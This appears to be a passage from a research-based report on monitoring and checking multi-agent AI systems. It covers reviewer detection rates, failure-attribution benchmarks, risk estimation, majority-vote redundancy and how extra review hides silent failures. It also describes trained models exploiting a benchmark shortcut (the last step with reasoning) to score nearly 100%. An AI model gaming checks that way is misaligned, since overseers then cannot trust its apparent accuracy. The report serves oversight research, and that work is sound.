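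The planted and natural errors also came from different kinds of tasks, which explains some of the gap. But a company that relies on planted errors could still underestimate how many real errors its reviewer misses. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones. If it finds 12 real errors, the company would assume there were 15 and that three got through, when there were actually 30 and 18 got through. The company can reduce this risk by planting errors taken from its own past failures.

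### Tracing a failure to its source

When a customer receives an invoice with the wrong date, the company needs to find out which agent made the mistake and at which step. Researchers call this *failure attribution*. They usually look for the earliest wrong step that decided the outcome, so an error that another agent repaired doesn't count.

Researchers still use Who&When, a test from 2025. According to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs from two systems built on GPT-4o. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) used it to compare older and newer methods running on a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. One of the original methods, which gives the model the whole trace and prompts it to find where the run went wrong, identified the right agent in 66% of runs and the exact step in 28%. The researchers' own method increased these figures to 70% and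 46%.

The method works backwards from the final result. It follows assignments from one agent to another and looks for recurring numbers, names and phrases. It then gives the model the connected steps in detail and an outline of the whole run.

Longer traces are much harder. LongRCA, a 2026 test, has 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. With two other models, the new method found the exact step in 22% and 24% of runs, and came within five steps in 33% and 36%. Giving the model the whole trace at once found the exact step in about 1%. The new method used about 22,000 tokens per trace, whereas examining every step in turn used as many as 950,000 and was right about 8% of the time.

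The tests differ in length, and the models also received the correct answer to each task in Who&When but not in LongRCA. Either way, a company should treat the named step as a place to start reading. Luo and colleagues did not test whether correcting that step would have made the run succeed, although the repair experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that choosing the right agent to fix can help a lot.

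Scores on a newer test look better but are harder to trust. *ReCast* (2026) describes the test, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failed runs. Its creators planted errors in successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know what caused each failure. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because existing methods score almost perfectly on them.

Xu and Gao found that some of these runs contain a clue to which step has the error. In one set of 311 runs, planting the error also stopped the agent's written reasoning after that step. Picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1. Models trained on these runs scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning after the error.

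*CatchBench* (2026) notes that Who&When Pro also starts with runs known to have failed. A method that does well on it might raise far too many false alarms when used as a live monitor.

Attribution works best when one agent's error spreads to others. If all 100 workers misread the dates independently, a method that has to identify one agent will select a worker, even though the useful fix is to add the missing rule. Comparing traces from different services would be more informative, because the same mistake in workers that had no contact suggests a shared cause.

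### Ranking finished runs by risk

A company may also want to know which finished work to recheck before anyone reports a failure. Ganguly and colleagues designed their estimator for this purpose. It estimates the chance that an agent's answer is wrong from each message the agent received and how the agent responded.

The estimator works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being wrong divided by the chance of being right. It starts with a score *b* based on signs of uncertainty in the agent's own answer. For each message, it then estimates two adjustments: *g*, which applies if the sender was right, and *w*, which applies if the sender was wrong. Since it doesn't know which is true, it weights them by the sender's estimated risk *s*. With one sender, the result is

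log-odds of an error = *b* + (1 − *s*)*g* + *sw*

Suppose *b* is −2 (a 12% risk), *g* is −0.5 and *w* is 1.5. The receiver's risk is then 13% if the sender had a 30% risk of being wrong, and 29% if the sender's risk was 80%. A negative *w* would suggest that the receiver corrected the sender's error. The receiver's risk becomes *s* for the next agent, so the estimate carries information along the whole chain.

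Ganguly and colleagues compared this estimator with one that sees only the final agent's task and answer, not the messages it received. With the messages, the estimator was about five percentage points more likely, on average, to rank a wrong answer as riskier than a right one. Including them helped in 46 of 54 comparisons on mathematics and medical questions. The estimator also works when the sender was right and the receiver went wrong by itself. In chains answering medical questions, it ranked such cases correctly 68% to 88% of the time, depending on the size of the model.

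These gains are useful but modest. With the smallest model, the rankings for medical questions were hardly better than chance, and with the largest model, an older method sometimes did better. The estimator also must be trained on finished runs with known answers. A company could use it to decide which services to recheck first, but shouldn't skip a service just because its score is low.

### Is redundancy worth the cost?

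Having several agents do the same work multiplies the cost, but Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Six Sigma Agent* that it can still save money if the agents are cheap. Their system splits a job into small actions, has five agents do each one and takes the most common answer. If the agents disagree too much, it adds more agents, up to 13. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions, compared with 50,000 for a single cheap model and 10,000 for GPT-4o. It also reports that the system costs 80% less than an expensive reasoning model.

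The figure of 3.4 is a manufacturing target, and the paper's appendix derives it from a formula instead of counting errors. If each agent is independently wrong 5% of the time, the chance that a majority of 13 is wrong is actually about one in a million. But the calculation depends on the agents making independent errors. The paper also gives a formula for correlated errors:

error rate ≤ (1 − ρ)*P* + ρ*p*

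Here *p* is one agent's error rate, *P* is the panel's error rate if the agents err independently, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The table shows the resulting upper limits. Patel and colleagues put the correlation at 0.08 for models from different families and 0.18 for one model with varied settings. The last row uses the average that Kohli measured across nine models from seven families.

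| Correlation | Errors per million, 5 agents | Errors per million, 13 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,160 | 1 |
| 0.08 | 5,100 | 4,000 |
| 0.18 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.391 | 20,300 | 19,600 |

With the paper's own correlation of 0.08, the limit for 13 agents is more than a thousand times the reported error rate. Adding eight agents to the first five lowers that limit only slightly. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that correlated agents all fail together. Kohli's models were also labelling sentences, not doing business tasks. Even so, the paper's evidence doesn't support its claim of 3.4 errors per million.

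Patel and colleagues rearranged the formula incorrectly when they concluded that 11 agents could still meet the target at a correlation of 0.99. Eleven agents would miss the target even with no correlation, and 13 would be guaranteed to meet it only if the correlation were below about 0.00005.

The cost saving also depends on the models' relative prices. About 11% of actions needed extra agents, so the average was 5.9 agents per action. For the panel to cost 80% less than a single call to an expensive model, each cheap call would have to cost about a thirtieth as much as the expensive one. If the cheap model costs a fifth as much, the ratio the paper uses elsewhere, the panel costs 18% more than the single call. The panel also takes about 47% longer than a single agent.

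Redundancy takes fewer resources when a system uses it only where a check finds a problem. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, fetching evidence again only after a failed check used 13% to 15% fewer web requests in normal runs than fetching it again every time, with the same success rates. In the date example, testing the instruction on ten known dates would take far less work than assigning five workers to every service. It would also catch a misreading that all five share, whereas a panel that adds agents only after a disagreement would accept it.

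### When extra review creates false confidence

More checking can make people trust a system too much, because it may reduce visible failures more than hidden ones. Zhou and colleagues compared a chain of agents with a version that had an extra route for the worker's evidence to reach the final decision. In matched runs with planted faults, the extra route cut the failure rate from 94.6% to 32.1%. But silent failures, where nothing signalled a problem when the fault occurred, fell only from 17.6% to 16.6% of runs.

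The share of failures that were silent therefore rose from 19% to 52%. Someone who judged the system by its alarms would think it had improved much more than it had. The exact figures are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers aimed most faults at the handoff that the extra route bypassed. They also counted some runs with the right answer as failures because the supporting evidence was incomplete.

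A good final result can also hide errors. In a smaller test, every run with the extra route succeeded, but in 97% of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence along the way. The system would have been vulnerable if both routes had carried the same error.

Sometimes a reviewer doesn't check the work it is given. Jia and colleagues instructed Table-Critic's judge to trust another agent's work, then planted errors in that work. With GPT-5, the system completed 6% of its usual tasks. With the weaker DeepSeek-V3, it completed 71%, because the judge often ignored the instruction and checked the work anyway. The case is extreme because few companies would tell a reviewer to trust everything.

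A company can guard against this by recording the reviewer's results on planted errors alongside its approvals. If the reviewer approved all 100 date conversions but missed nine of the ten swapped dates that the company planted, its approvals are almost no evidence that the dates are right.
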